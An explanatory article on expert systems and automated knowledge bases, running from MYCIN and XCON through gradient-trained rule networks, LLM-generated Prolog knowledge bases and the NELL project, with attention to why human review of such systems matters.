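# Expert Systems Without Human Input: Autonomy and Human Review in Automated Knowledge Systems

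## What is an expert system, and what human input does it need?

An expert system is a computer program that answers questions in one field by applying rules to facts. Researchers at Stanford University under Edward Feigenbaum began building these programs around 1965, first for chemistry and later for medicine. The idea spread through industry in the 1980s. The name went out of fashion in the 1990s, but large business software vendors kept using the method under the label "business rules".

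In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialization as well as competence, and preferred to ask how well a given program does on a specific set of tasks. They pointed out that an ordinary payroll program also contains knowledge, in the form of tax law. However, its programmers have written that law into code that does only one thing. An expert system keeps its knowledge in a separate, readable store, so the same tax rules could be used both to compute a paycheck and to show an employee the effect of two more deductions.

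People filled the knowledge stores of early expert systems by hand. Researchers have long wanted a system that would build its own store and reason from it with almost no human help. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on which kind of help one means.

### A small example

Suppose a town pays a winter heating grant and wants a program to decide who receives it. An official writes down three rules:

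1. IF the applicant is 67 or older, THEN the applicant is a pensioner.
2. IF the household's income is below 1,500 a month, THEN the household has a low income.
3. IF the applicant is a pensioner AND the household has a low income, THEN the town pays the grant.

These rules make up the knowledge base, the stored facts and rules that an expert system uses to reach conclusions. A real knowledge base would also hold standing facts, such as a list of the town's postcodes. The inference engine is the part of the program that applies the rules to the facts of a case.

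Suppose an applicant is 70 and has an income of 1,400. The engine compares the IF part of each rule with the facts on file. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds the fact that the applicant is a pensioner. Rule 2 also matches, so it adds that the household has a low income. Rule 3 did not match at the start because neither of its conditions was on file. Now both are, and the engine concludes that the town pays. If a user asks for an explanation, the program can show that it reached this conclusion through rule 3, whose conditions were established by rules 1 and 2.

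Working from facts to conclusions in this way is called forward chaining. The engine can also start from a question and work backward, which is called backward chaining. To determine whether the town pays, it starts with rule 3, which would settle the question but has two conditions. Rule 1 can establish the first from the applicant's age, and rule 2 can establish the second from the income, so the program prompts for each in turn. The answer is the same, but the program requests only the data its rules require.

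The next applicant is a widow of 62 with an income of 1,000. The town's regulations treat widowed people as pensioners from the age of 60, and the official forgot to mention it. The engine works correctly and refuses her the grant. The error is easy to fix by adding a fourth rule about widowed applicants, without changing the engine. But first, a person who knows the regulations has to see the refusal and recognize that it is wrong.

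### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

This is a nuisance with three rules, but it becomes the main expense when there are thousands. The field calls this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, meaning that getting expert knowledge into a knowledge base by hand is slow and expensive. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibit text from the mid-1980s, describes the standard method of the time as conversation with human experts. Two systems show what that method could achieve and what it cost.

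MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs for severe infections. Its rules came from infectious disease specialists, with additions from published cases and hundreds of medical records at three hospitals. One elaborate rule has seven conditions and concludes, with a strength of 0.5, that the fungus cryptococcus is probably not among the causes of the infection. The physician Victor Yu wrote it and attached a justification and a journal reference.

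An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded evaluation, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten patients with infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, choosing difficult cases with a range of causes. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random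 order and a uniform format, and did not know that a computer had produced some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
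| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, and the five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. But it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. Scores were low all round, and the raters disagreed about what to prescribe. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the raters chose penicillin, while the other four raters wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. Whoever writes the rule for that case has to choose between the two expert opinions.

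Still, MYCIN never entered clinical use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as a research system that needed further evaluation of its reliability and effectiveness before routine use. The blinded trial provided part of that evaluation, but Yu and colleagues wrote that it left open whether practicing physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patient care, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. Using MYCIN was also laborious. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, the physician types in answer after answer, and the program connects the spinal fluid cultures with meningitis only after the fifteenth numbered prompt. Since MYCIN's advice had held up well against that of the specialists, these open questions and the typing are the most likely reasons it was not adopted.

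XCON went into daily use, so its history shows how much work a knowledge base needs after the prototype. The program, originally called R1, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers pick components freely, so most orders were one of a kind. XCON took an order, added any missing components and drew diagrams showing where each of the 90 or so components went.

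John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built the system, describes its early history in *The Formative Years* (1981). The first prototype, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it held half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He got this knowledge by showing the program's output to experts and waiting for them to object. Each objection led to a conversation that produced several new rules. He came to think that experts could explain much of what they knew only when they saw a mistake. For two subtasks, they had sworn that they had already given him all the relevant knowledge, but they were wrong.

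In late 1979, six experts tested XCON by examining its output for 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital put the program to work. But the 50 orders were a tiny sample of what customers could ask for, and from May to the end of 1980 the staff who supervised XCON filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

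A rewrite in 1980 cut the rules to about 500, but by December they were back up to 850. Stephen Polit of Digital put the number at 2,500 in *R1 And Beyond*, an edited version of a 1983 talk. Bobrow and colleagues gave about 3,500 in 1986, though that figure was probably already old when it appeared, and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen gave 6,200 in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987). Bobrow and colleagues also sorted 2,500 added rules by purpose. About half refined what the program already did, about 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and 15 percent extended the program to tasks such as cable layout.

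The staff grew as the number of rules grew. Digital planned on 12 people for the group's first year: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and extend the rules, and three to get information moving between departments. McDermott reports that the five needed about three months each to become proficient in the programming language. But Polit recalled that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over maintenance, which he thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later set up a training program with fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship.

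Bobrow and colleagues estimate that turning the prototype into the product took more than 50 person-years. The system grew from 700 rules to 3,500, or roughly one net new rule per person per week, although much of the work went into rewriting and testing. The effort was worthwhile, since XCON was by then configuring over 97 percent of orders for Digital's main line of computers. But the work never ended, and Soloway and colleagues found that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) recall in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator* that the knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and Digital had to divide the rules into modules so that its maintainers could specialize. Wright and colleagues built a similar program at the telephone company AT&T, where they saw nearly the same rate of change in some products.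 They were troubled most that the engineers maintaining the knowledge had no control over when the changes came.

KRAKEN is a tool meant to let experts write rules themselves, without a programmer. According to Russ (2003), in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, experts entered about five to seven rules each in an evaluation of the tool. Russ proposed that software should learn the rules from examples instead, because people find it easier to describe a case than to state a rule.

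### The aim of a system that supplies its own knowledge

Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist, goes further in *Development of an Adaptive Multi-Domain Artificial Intelligence System Built using Machine Learning* (2024). He describes how a program can learn about a field that nobody prepared it for and develop lines of reasoning that lead to decisions there. A generative AI model, which produces text on request, drafts the network of rules and the training data, and a training process then tunes the result. For the draft, the model can draw on available sources or on what it learned during its own earlier training. Straub calls this a small step toward artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could handle a new kind of problem as a person does, and he acknowledges that his version must go through a learning process before it can be used.

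The ultimate aim is a system that reasons about a field with no human interaction beyond setting the initial parameters and helping with access to data. Initial parameters are what people set before the system runs, such as its field, goal, sources and limits. People could still review the work at several stages, but the system would not have to wait for them.

"No human interaction" covers several different jobs, and the older systems help to pull them apart.

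| Human contribution | MYCIN | XCON in 1980 | The aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the field and goal | The Stanford team | Digital and McDermott | People, through the initial parameters |
| Supplying knowledge | Specialists, with published cases and hospital records | Configuration experts, through McDermott | Software, from data that people open to it |
| Setting weights (how strongly a rule counts) | The author of the rule | Nobody, since a rule either matches or does not | Software, by training |
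| Entering case data | The physician, prompt by prompt | Whoever keyed in the purchase order | A data feed that people connect |
| Approving decisions | The treating physician | A supervisor who checked the diagrams | Nobody, unless people choose to |
| Correcting errors | Infectious disease experts | The maintenance group | Nobody, unless people choose to |

An expert system can do without one kind of human input and still depend on another. Once XCON had an order, it worked through about 1,000 steps with nobody at the keyboard, which MYCIN could not do, but it depended on people for every rule it had. A program that wrote all its own rules could still need a clerk to type in an applicant's age before it could proceed. Calling a system autonomous is therefore not very informative without specifying which kinds of human input it does not need.

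Every design needs the human input in the first row, which covers more than it seems to. In July 1980 a manager at one of Digital's plants complained that XCON was less useful than it could be because it added the missing parts to every incomplete order. This surprised McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building XCON. But about a fifth of orders came in incomplete, and the plant's practice was to assemble what it could while asking the customer about the rest. XCON did what it was built to do, but that goal did not suit the people using it. Its rules were also written for customers who would put the computer to typical use, so they failed for those who ordered many near-identical machines for a special purpose. Undoing each of these judgments took about 50 to 100 additional rules.

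MYCIN's goal contained a more serious judgment about how broadly to treat infections. Neither MYCIN nor the physicians who had treated the ten patients left a treatable pathogen uncovered, but the physicians prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed fewer drugs. Broad treatment guards against a missed infection, while narrow treatment spares the patient side effects, so choosing between them depends on values as much as medicine. The choice of sources also matters, because prescribing habits and bacterial drug resistance differ by region, and a knowledge base built from one region's hospitals may give poor advice in another. Even the town with its heating grant has to decide whether income means income before or after rent, and whether it would rather pay a few people wrongly or refuse a few wrongly.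 A system that gathered its own rules would still depend on somebody's answers to such questions, or on whatever answers its sources happened to contain.

### Input and review

The last two rows of the table describe human review, while the others describe input. Input is what a system needs to run. In human review, a person examines the system's knowledge or decisions and has the power to change them. A system can run without this review.

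One can distinguish input from review by imagining the system without the person. Pride, a Xerox program described by Bobrow and colleagues, helped engineers design the paper path inside copiers. When a design broke a constraint and the program's stored advice could not fix it, the program prompted the engineer for guidance. Work on that design stopped without the engineer, so the guidance was input. XCON's supervisor checked finished diagrams before technicians built anything from them. This was review, because without him XCON would have kept producing diagrams at the same rate, including those with mistakes. Digital could have programmed XCON to hold each diagram until he signed it. His absence would then have stopped deliveries, but only because someone had chosen to require his signature.

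Correction counts as review under this definition, since the program runs without it, but at Digital it also supplied much of the new knowledge. The problem reports of 1980 fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and mistakes by the person reporting. An engineer had to sort these reports before his colleagues could write the missing rules. Polit warned that a knowledge system without updates soon becomes obsolete. At XCON's rate of change, up to half the rules might be out of date after a year, and the program would still apply them.

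Removing human input is therefore a hard engineering problem, because the system does not work until someone has solved it. An organization can remove human review without any engineering by no longer paying for it, and nothing in the program's operation will show that the review has stopped.

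## How could a system write and tune its own rules?

A system that builds its own knowledge base has to write the rules and set how much weight each one carries. Researchers automated the weighting long before the rule writing, because weights are numbers and computers are good at searching for numbers.

In MYCIN, the author of a rule chose its strength. *The Automatic Training of Rule Bases that Use Numerical Uncertainty Representations*, a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2013, proposed finding such strengths by numerical optimization. Tests on a simple classifier suggested that the method could supplement interviews with experts. The paper also raised a problem of accountability, because a strength found by an optimizer has no author who can defend it the way Victor Yu could defend the 0.5 in his cryptococcus rule.

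### Tuning the weights of fixed rules

Jeremy Straub's gradient descent trained expert system is a recent version of the same idea. People write the rules, and training adjusts the rules' weights but cannot add a rule. The training uses gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which makes many small changes to the weights, each meant to reduce the error.

Straub (2021), in *Gradient descent training expert system*, describes the software. A fact in a classical expert system is either true or false, but here it has a value from 0 to 1, which can stand for a probability or a degree. Each rule takes exactly two input facts and computes one output fact. Each input has a weight between 0 and 1, and the two weights sum to 1. An association with more than two inputs needs several rules in a chain. Straub calls the resulting graph of facts and rules a rule-fact network. A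 rule's output is the weighted average of its inputs:

output = F₁ × W₁ + F₂ × W₂

Suppose the town with the heating grant wants to rank applicants by need. An official writes two rules. Rule 1 computes how expensive a house is to heat (D) from how badly insulated it is (A) and how old its boiler is (B). Rule 2 computes the household's need (E) from D and from how short of money the household is (C). The official guesses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for rule 1, and 0.7 and 0.3 for rule 2. For a household with A = 0.9, B = 0.3 and C = 0.5, the engine computes:

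D = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66

E = 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.612

A social worker who knows the household puts its need at 0.70, and training takes that figure as the target. The software begins with the relative error, which is the gap between result and target divided by the larger of the two:

ΔR = |result − target| / max(result, target) = 0.088 / 0.70 ≈ 0.126

It then works out how much each input contributes to E. An input's contribution (Cᵢ) is its own weight multiplied by every later weight that its influence has to pass through. D feeds E directly, so its contribution is 0.7. A acts on E only through D, so its contribution is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If a fact can reach the target by several routes, only the largest contribution counts. The change to each weight is then:

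change = (Cᵢ / C_total) × V × ΔR

V is the velocity, a number between 0 and 1 that people set to limit the size of each step. Straub often uses 0.1. C_total is a sum of contributions, and the published versions compute it differently. Milbrath, Rivard and Straub (2024), in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Gradient Descent-Trained Defensible Blackboard Architecture System*, add up only the contributions along the most influential path from a chosen starting fact to the target. Starting from A, that gives 0.42 + 0.7 = 1.12, and one round of training makes these changes:

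| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in rule 1 | 0.6 | +0.0047 | 0.6047 |
| B in rule 1 | 0.4 | −0.0047 | 0.3953 |
| D in rule 2 | 0.7 | +0.0079 | 0.7079 |
| C in rule 2 | 0.3 | −0.0079 | 0.2921 |

The formula gives only the size of a change, since ΔR is never negative. The direction depends on which of a rule's two inputs is higher. The result was too low, so the higher input in each rule gains weight and the lower one loses the same amount. With the new weights, E is 0.615, which closes about 4 percent of the gap, and further rounds close more of it. In Straub's 2021 software, C_total includes every contributor, including B and C, so it would be 1.70 here and each step would be about a third smaller.

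Straub's formula differs slightly from ordinary gradient descent. Raising A's weight by 0.01 would lift E by 0.0042, while raising D's weight by the same amount would lift it by only 0.0016, because D and C have similar values and shifting weight between them has little effect. Ordinary gradient descent would therefore change A's weight more than D's, but Straub's formula does the opposite because it uses the weights and ignores the distance between the inputs. The procedure still moves the result toward the target, but it may take a less direct route.

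### Right answers from wrong rules

Straub (2021), in *Expert System Gradient Descent Style Training*, tested the method on artificial networks. In each run, a program generated a random network to serve as the truth and recorded its output. It then made a copy with the weights reset and trained the copy to give the same output. In other runs Straub first replaced some of the copy's rules with wrong ones, or replaced all of them at random. These are the errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, for networks of 100 facts and 100 rules after 100 rounds of training:

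| Rules in the trained copy | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| 10% wrong | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| 25% wrong | 0.087 | 0.048 |
| 50% wrong | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| All random | 0.226 | 0.201 |

The rules mattered far more than the training. With the correct rules, the mean error fell to 0.090 after one round of training and was 0.091 after a thousand. The median fell from 0.064 to 0.038 because long training improved the runs that were already good, but it also made the bad ones worse, which kept the mean from falling.

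The rows with wrong rules are harder to interpret. Straub took them as a sign of robustness, since small mistakes in drafting a network might do little harm. But he also thought the weights were probably compensating for the wrong rules, which could leave facts in the middle of the network with values far from the true ones. Some of the wrong rules may also have had no bearing on the fact he measured. If the weights do compensate, a network can give the right answer for false reasons, which is a serious fault in a system whose reasons people are supposed to be able to read. A low error would then also be poor evidence that the rules are correct.

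Instead of writing specific rules, Straub tried connecting every fact to every other and letting training reduce the weights of useless links to zero. This takes hundreds of rules even with only 11 facts. The mean error was 0.312, compared with 0.114 for a network of the same size with the right rules, and a thousand runs took 23 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

Milbrath and colleagues found another weakness. Training could pass through a good solution and go on to a worse one, so the average error after 500 rounds was 0.128, the same as after 10. When they kept the best weights found during training, the average error after 500 rounds fell to 0.011. However, they measured the error on the same target used for training, so the result shows only that the weights can fit a known case, which is much easier than getting a new one right. Straub left tests in real-world fields to later work.

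### What fixed rules protect against

Straub keeps the rules fixed mainly because a neural network can learn a link that is not causal. Suppose a careless clerk on the north side of town used to lose application forms, so past records show more refusals there. A neural network that receives postcodes could learn to refuse people from the north side. The rule-fact network has no rule leading from postcode to grant, so there is no weight for training to raise, however strong the pattern in the records. Straub (2023) writes in *Review and assessment of prior work on and future directions* that the system cannot learn changes that "jump out of" the pathways that people created or validated.

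The protection has a gap even when people write every rule, because training can come close to deleting a condition. The town pays its grant only to pensioners with low incomes. A weighted average does not express "and" very well, since with equal weights a rich pensioner scores 0.5. Milbrath and colleagues let the designer set thresholds for a rule, so that its output takes effect only if it falls between them. A lower threshold of 0.9 would rule out the rich pensioner. But if the training data came from years when clerks hardly enforced the income limit, training could shift the weights to 0.95 for age and 0.05 for income, and the rich pensioner would score 0.95 and pass. The rule on file would still list both conditions, so an auditor who read the rules without the weights would not see that income no longer affected the decision.

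A ban on new links leaves a larger gap when a language model writes the rules, because the model learns from text that is full of associations between postcodes and poverty. If it drafts a rule that leads from postcode to need, that link has a weight, and training on the clerk's records can raise it. The ban doesn't remove a bad link that was there from the start. Someone has to notice the rule, which is one reason to have a person review a generated network before training.

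### Letting software draft the network

Straub describes the hand-built network as the main limitation of his approach, because it takes time to build and people can only build one for a field they already understand well. In *Automating the Design and Development of Gradient Descent Trained Expert System Networks* (2022), he proposed starting with a network larger and denser than the application needs. Software trains and prunes it, a person reviews what is left, and software trains it again. The best results had a mean error of 3.9 percent and a median of 1.2 percent. An oversized network is likely to include links that no expert would have drawn, so the reviewer has to exclude them, as the fixed rules used to do.

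*Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) goes further in learning rules from data. It presents a system of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. People set the maximum number of rules and conditions, and gradient descent does all the training. On 40 datasets, the system outperformed other explainable classifiers and an equivalent system trained by a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate rules. People can read its rules, but they cannot tell from a rule alone whether the pattern behind it is causal.

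Straub's 2024 pipeline uses a generative model to draft the rules. The most detailed public outline of the steps is Powerdrill's *Development of an Adaptive Multi-Domain Artificial Intelligence System*, a machine-generated digest that expands several of the paper's abbreviations wrongly, so its details are only a rough guide. The model first describes the field in ordinary English, and a translation module turns the description into facts and rules. The model also writes example cases, and another translation module turns each case into input values and a desired output. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

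Translation is hard because an inference engine matches names exactly. If the model writes "pensioner" in one rule and "retired person" in another, the engine treats them as unrelated facts and cannot chain the rules together. The module therefore has to enforce one vocabulary across everything the model writes.

In the digest's worked example, the generative model correctly identified the main parts of the human body, such as the head and neck, the trunk and the limbs, and described muscles and their functions. The digest mentions human help for the finer breakdown. The example shows that a model can draft the outline of a well-documented field. Neither the digest nor the abstract of *Development of an Adaptive Multi-Domain Artificial Intelligence System* gives an error rate for a finished system, so a system that goes from initial parameters to sound decisions without human help remains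 a proposal.

The design is also circular, because the model writes both the rules and the examples used to tune them. Suppose it writes a mistaken rule that the town treats widowed people as pensioners only from 67, and the same mistake leads it to write an example in which the town refuses a widow of 62. The rule and the example agree, so training doesn't reveal the error. McDermott found XCON's missing knowledge by showing its output to people who knew better, but this design includes no such people.

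Training data from a separate source would avoid this circularity. One project that used Straub's 2021 software was a tool for recommending federal sentences. It took its rules from the US sentencing guidelines and its training data from the sentencing commission's records, so the records can contradict the rules. But somebody had to know that both sources existed and described the same decisions.

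### Extracting a knowledge base from a language model

Straub's pipeline does not specify how to cover a field systematically when questioning a model. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for this. The user supplies a root concept, such as Plato, along with a breadth (the maximum number of related concepts to request at each step) and a depth (the number of steps to move away from the root).

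The program keeps a queue of concepts that starts with only the root. It takes the first concept from the queue and prompts the language model for related concepts and the relations between them. It adds each new concept to the back of the queue, one level deeper, and skips any concept it has already visited or that lies beyond the depth limit. The program writes each answer as a line of Prolog, a language for facts and rules, with a built-in inference engine. A line might record that Plato founded the Academy, with the model's explanation as a comment beside it. At the end, the program removes duplicates and checks that the file is valid Prolog.

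The number of queries grows quickly with depth. With a breadth of 10 and a depth of 1, the program makes 11 queries, which take less than a minute and cost about 12 cents. With a breadth of 30 and a depth of 2, it makes just under 1,000 queries, which Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate would take an hour, cost $10.50 and produce some 25,000 facts. One more level would take nearly 30,000 queries and 30 hours, cost $325 and produce about 750,000 facts. By comparison, Digital spent more than 50 person-years on XCON's 3,500 rules.

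The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because nearly everything the method produces is a fact, not a rule. A file may state that A causes B and that B causes C, but Prolog will not infer that A causes C until somebody adds a rule that causes can chain. Garrido-Merchán and Puente also tested little reasoning. They loaded the files for 25 further topics into a Prolog engine and requested a single concept from each. Every file loaded and every query returned an answer without error, which shows that the files are valid but not that someone could use them to decide a case.

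Their main test measured accuracy. They built knowledge bases on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, drew ten random lines from each, and checked the 250 lines by hand against encyclopedias and academic sources. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, 248 of the 250 lines were correct (99.2 percent). The two mistakes were a malformed year in an entry on Thomas Aquinas and a relation that referred back to itself. GPT-4.1 made one mistake in 250 lines.

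A sample of 250 leaves some uncertainty about the rest. Garrido-Merchán and Puente use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. For n checked facts and 95 percent confidence, the margin is:

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 500) ≈ 0.086

Subtracting this from 0.992 gives a lower bound of 0.906, so they can be fairly confident that at least 90.6 percent of the lines are correct, as long as the sample represents the whole.

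The bound depends on the checking, and there are reasons to think the checking was lenient. Garrido-Merchán and Puente do not identify the checkers, or say how many there were or what they knew about the topics. The topics were among the best documented in the humanities: Aristotle, Kafka, and the French Revolution. For every related concept, the program writes one line declaring that it is a concept and another linking it to its parent, and such lines are hard to get wrong. Some of the sampled lines were Prolog housekeeping and made no claim. The test also covered only the lines present in the files, so a missing fact, like the town's forgotten rule for widows, could not lower the score.

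Garrido-Merchán and Puente offer a second argument that 250 checks are enough. They first calculated directly that they needed about 3,120. They then assumed that a topic has only about 10,000 plausible facts, and calculated that this reduced the requirement to 258. But their expression, 200 × ln(400,000), equals about 2,580, so by their own argument, they needed about ten times as many checks as they made. The bound of 90.6 percent comes from a separate calculation and is unaffected.

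They also tried to automate the checking by comparing 76 facts on four topics with Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit. Only 36 matched. Another 26 failed the comparison, but a check by hand found that 24 of these were mismatched names. A search for *Hamlet*, for example, had found the 1948 film instead of the play. Counting those 24 as correct gives 60 out of 62, or 96.8 percent, but that leaves out 14 facts that they could not confirm or refute using Wikidata. The automatic check worked for dates of birth and death, but for authorship a person had to correct the mismatches. It was no use for the nine claims about who influenced whom, which take the most judgment, because none of them matched.

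Even a precision of 99.2 percent leaves about 200 false facts in a file of 25,000. At the lower bound of 90.6 percent, about 2,350 would be false. How much harm they do depends on how the system later uses them.

### Law and medicine

In *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models*, Billi, Pisano and Sanchi (2024) used GPT-4o to write rules for Facilex, an existing Prolog expert system that advises lawyers on cooperation between courts in the European Union. They gave the model some of Facilex's rules as examples, along with Article 4 of the law on the European Arrest Warrant, which lists the grounds on which a country may refuse to hand a person over. They asked it to write the missing rules without inventing new facts. The model then listed possible mistakes in its rules, a knowledge engineer picked out the real ones, and the model revised the rules.

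All the rules from the main test ran. The model wrote 27 conditions, and 23 matched the expert's version. The differences included two redundant conditions and two that the model phrased negatively but the expert phrased positively. Billi and colleagues judged that the core legal reasoning was right but that continuous human supervision remained essential. The evidence covers only a few provisions, and the evaluators were knowledge engineers comparing the output with an existing expert version.

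Their published examples show why running without errors is a weak test. Under Article 4(6), a country may refuse to hand over one of its own nationals or residents to serve a sentence abroad if it undertakes to carry out the sentence itself. The model noted that its rule might not express this undertaking clearly, and the engineer told it to fix that. The revised rule instead checks whether the offence is on a list, which contains only three placeholders and a comment saying to replace them with actual offences. Prolog would accept this rule, but because the list contains no real offences, the system would never find that Article 4(6) applied.

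A rule that the model drew from a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice has a subtler problem. According to the model's own summary, a court deciding whether a person is "staying" in a country must make an overall assessment of several factors, including the length of the stay and the person's family and economic ties. The model joined these factors with "and", which turned each one into a requirement. Read literally, the rule means that a person with no family in the country is not "staying" there, however long they have lived and worked there. Billi and colleagues rated the accuracy of the case-law rules as strong, and this rule does include every factor, so a reviewer who only checks that the factors are present would miss the error.

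When someone already knows the right answers, software can filter out many bad programs. In *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, OpenAI's o3 model translates statutes and the facts of a case into Prolog. The researchers keep a program only if it runs without errors and reaches the known answer. If it fails, the model gets one more attempt with the error messages, and if that also fails, the researchers discard the case. They also sent a random subset of early programs to human experts. The filter is a good way to collect working examples, but a system entering a new field has no known answers to filter by. Straub's results also suggest some caution about programs that pass, since wrong rules can produce a right answer.

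The worst results come from medicine. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Generated Formal Knowledge*, Haurel, Brun and d'Aquin (2026) had a language model write Prolog programs for 100 diagnostic problems. In one problem of this kind, a patient has sudden weakness on the left side and a swollen leg after a long journey. The answer is a hole between the chambers of the heart, which lets a clot pass from the leg to the brain. None of the programs gave the right diagnosis. Nineteen would not load, 23 failed while running, and 58 finished but gave a wrong diagnosis.

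The score of zero may partly reflect the model used, Cogito, a small open model with 14 billion parameters that had no special training for the task and no worked examples in its prompt. Among the programs that returned a diagnosis, about 71 percent agreed with the answer the model had written in plain English alongside the program, so the translation into Prolog mostly preserved the model's answer. Either that answer was wrong every time, or the automatic grader, GPT-4o, was too strict in comparing a one-word conclusion with a full written answer. Haurel and colleagues treat the result as a baseline to improve with further training.

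The experiments with Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o used models much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Current models would probably make fewer simple mistakes, such as broken syntax and leftover placeholders. It is less clear that they would do better where the source leaves a judgment open, as with the factors in the court's assessment.

### Keeping the model away from the decision

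Some work from late 2026 gives the language model a smaller role. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system that turns a factory's maintenance records into searchable knowledge about failures. Hand-written rules and a language model label each record independently. When the model was allowed to overrule the rules, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82.1 to 75.0 percent. The model had taken the work type "preventive" literally, so it classed real wear failures as planned maintenance, and 99 failures disappeared from the data. Under a revised policy, diagnostic accuracy stayed at its original level, and accuracy in labeling repair actions rose from 93 to 95 percent.

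The drop amounts to only two more wrong answers on a 28-question diagnostic test. The records were also synthetic, and the table of abbreviations behind the rules was written together with the program that generated the records. Real records would contain abbreviations the rules don't cover, and the model might well handle those better. The 99 lost failures matter more, because they came from a single misreading that the model repeated across the data.

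*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, includes a stricter arrangement. The language model only translates a person's words into fields, each with a closed list of permitted values. If the model returns anything else, the program refuses the request and reports which field was wrong. The decision rules use only values that pass this check. For the heating grant, the model could turn "my husband died last spring" into the marital status "widowed", but it could not add a new status or decide who gets the money. It could still choose the wrong value from the list, and the program would accept it. Somebody also has to write the lists and the decision rules beforehand, which is the work Straub's pipeline was meant to take over.

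## What happens to a knowledge base that grows without human correction?

Garrido-Merchán and Puente's program made one pass through a topic. A system that supplied its own knowledge would have to keep adding facts for years, and what it added could depend on what it had already stored. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried this with NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which they ran for more than seven years from January 2010.

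### NELL

NELL read web pages and stored facts from them. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) describe starting it with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which company makes which product. They gave it 10 to 15 examples of each and specified which categories exclude each other, so that an athlete could not also be a city.

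About once a day, NELL ran a cycle in which several programs looked for new facts. One learned phrases from 500 million web pages. If known cities often followed the words "mayor of", it treated other names after those words as likely cities. Another searched lists and tables, and a third classified names by their form, such as whether they ended in "college". Every tenth cycle, a fourth program looked for rules, for example that an athlete in the NBA plays basketball. NELL accepted a fact if one program gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several programs proposed it with less confidence. It never removed an accepted fact, and the programs used the accepted facts as examples to learn from in the next cycle.

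After 67 days NELL held 242,453 facts. The researchers drew 100 at random from each third of the run, and several judges checked them.

| Cycles | Facts added | Precision (share true) | Wrong facts added (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Overall precision was 74 percent, so about 64,000 of the facts were wrong. An estimate from a sample of 100 can be off by up to ten points, but the fall from 90 to 57 percent is too large to be due to chance.

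The fall was partly because the task got harder, since NELL found the easy facts first. But Carlson and colleagues also found mistakes that led to more mistakes. NELL had correctly accepted "cookies" as a baked good. Web pages also use the word for the small files that browsers store, so NELL learned to treat the phrase "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good. It then used that phrase to find "persistent cookies". The program that classified names by their word forms had learned that names ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so the two programs agreed and NELL accepted the new entry. Requiring two programs to agree was supposed to keep such errors out, but both had learned from the same word.

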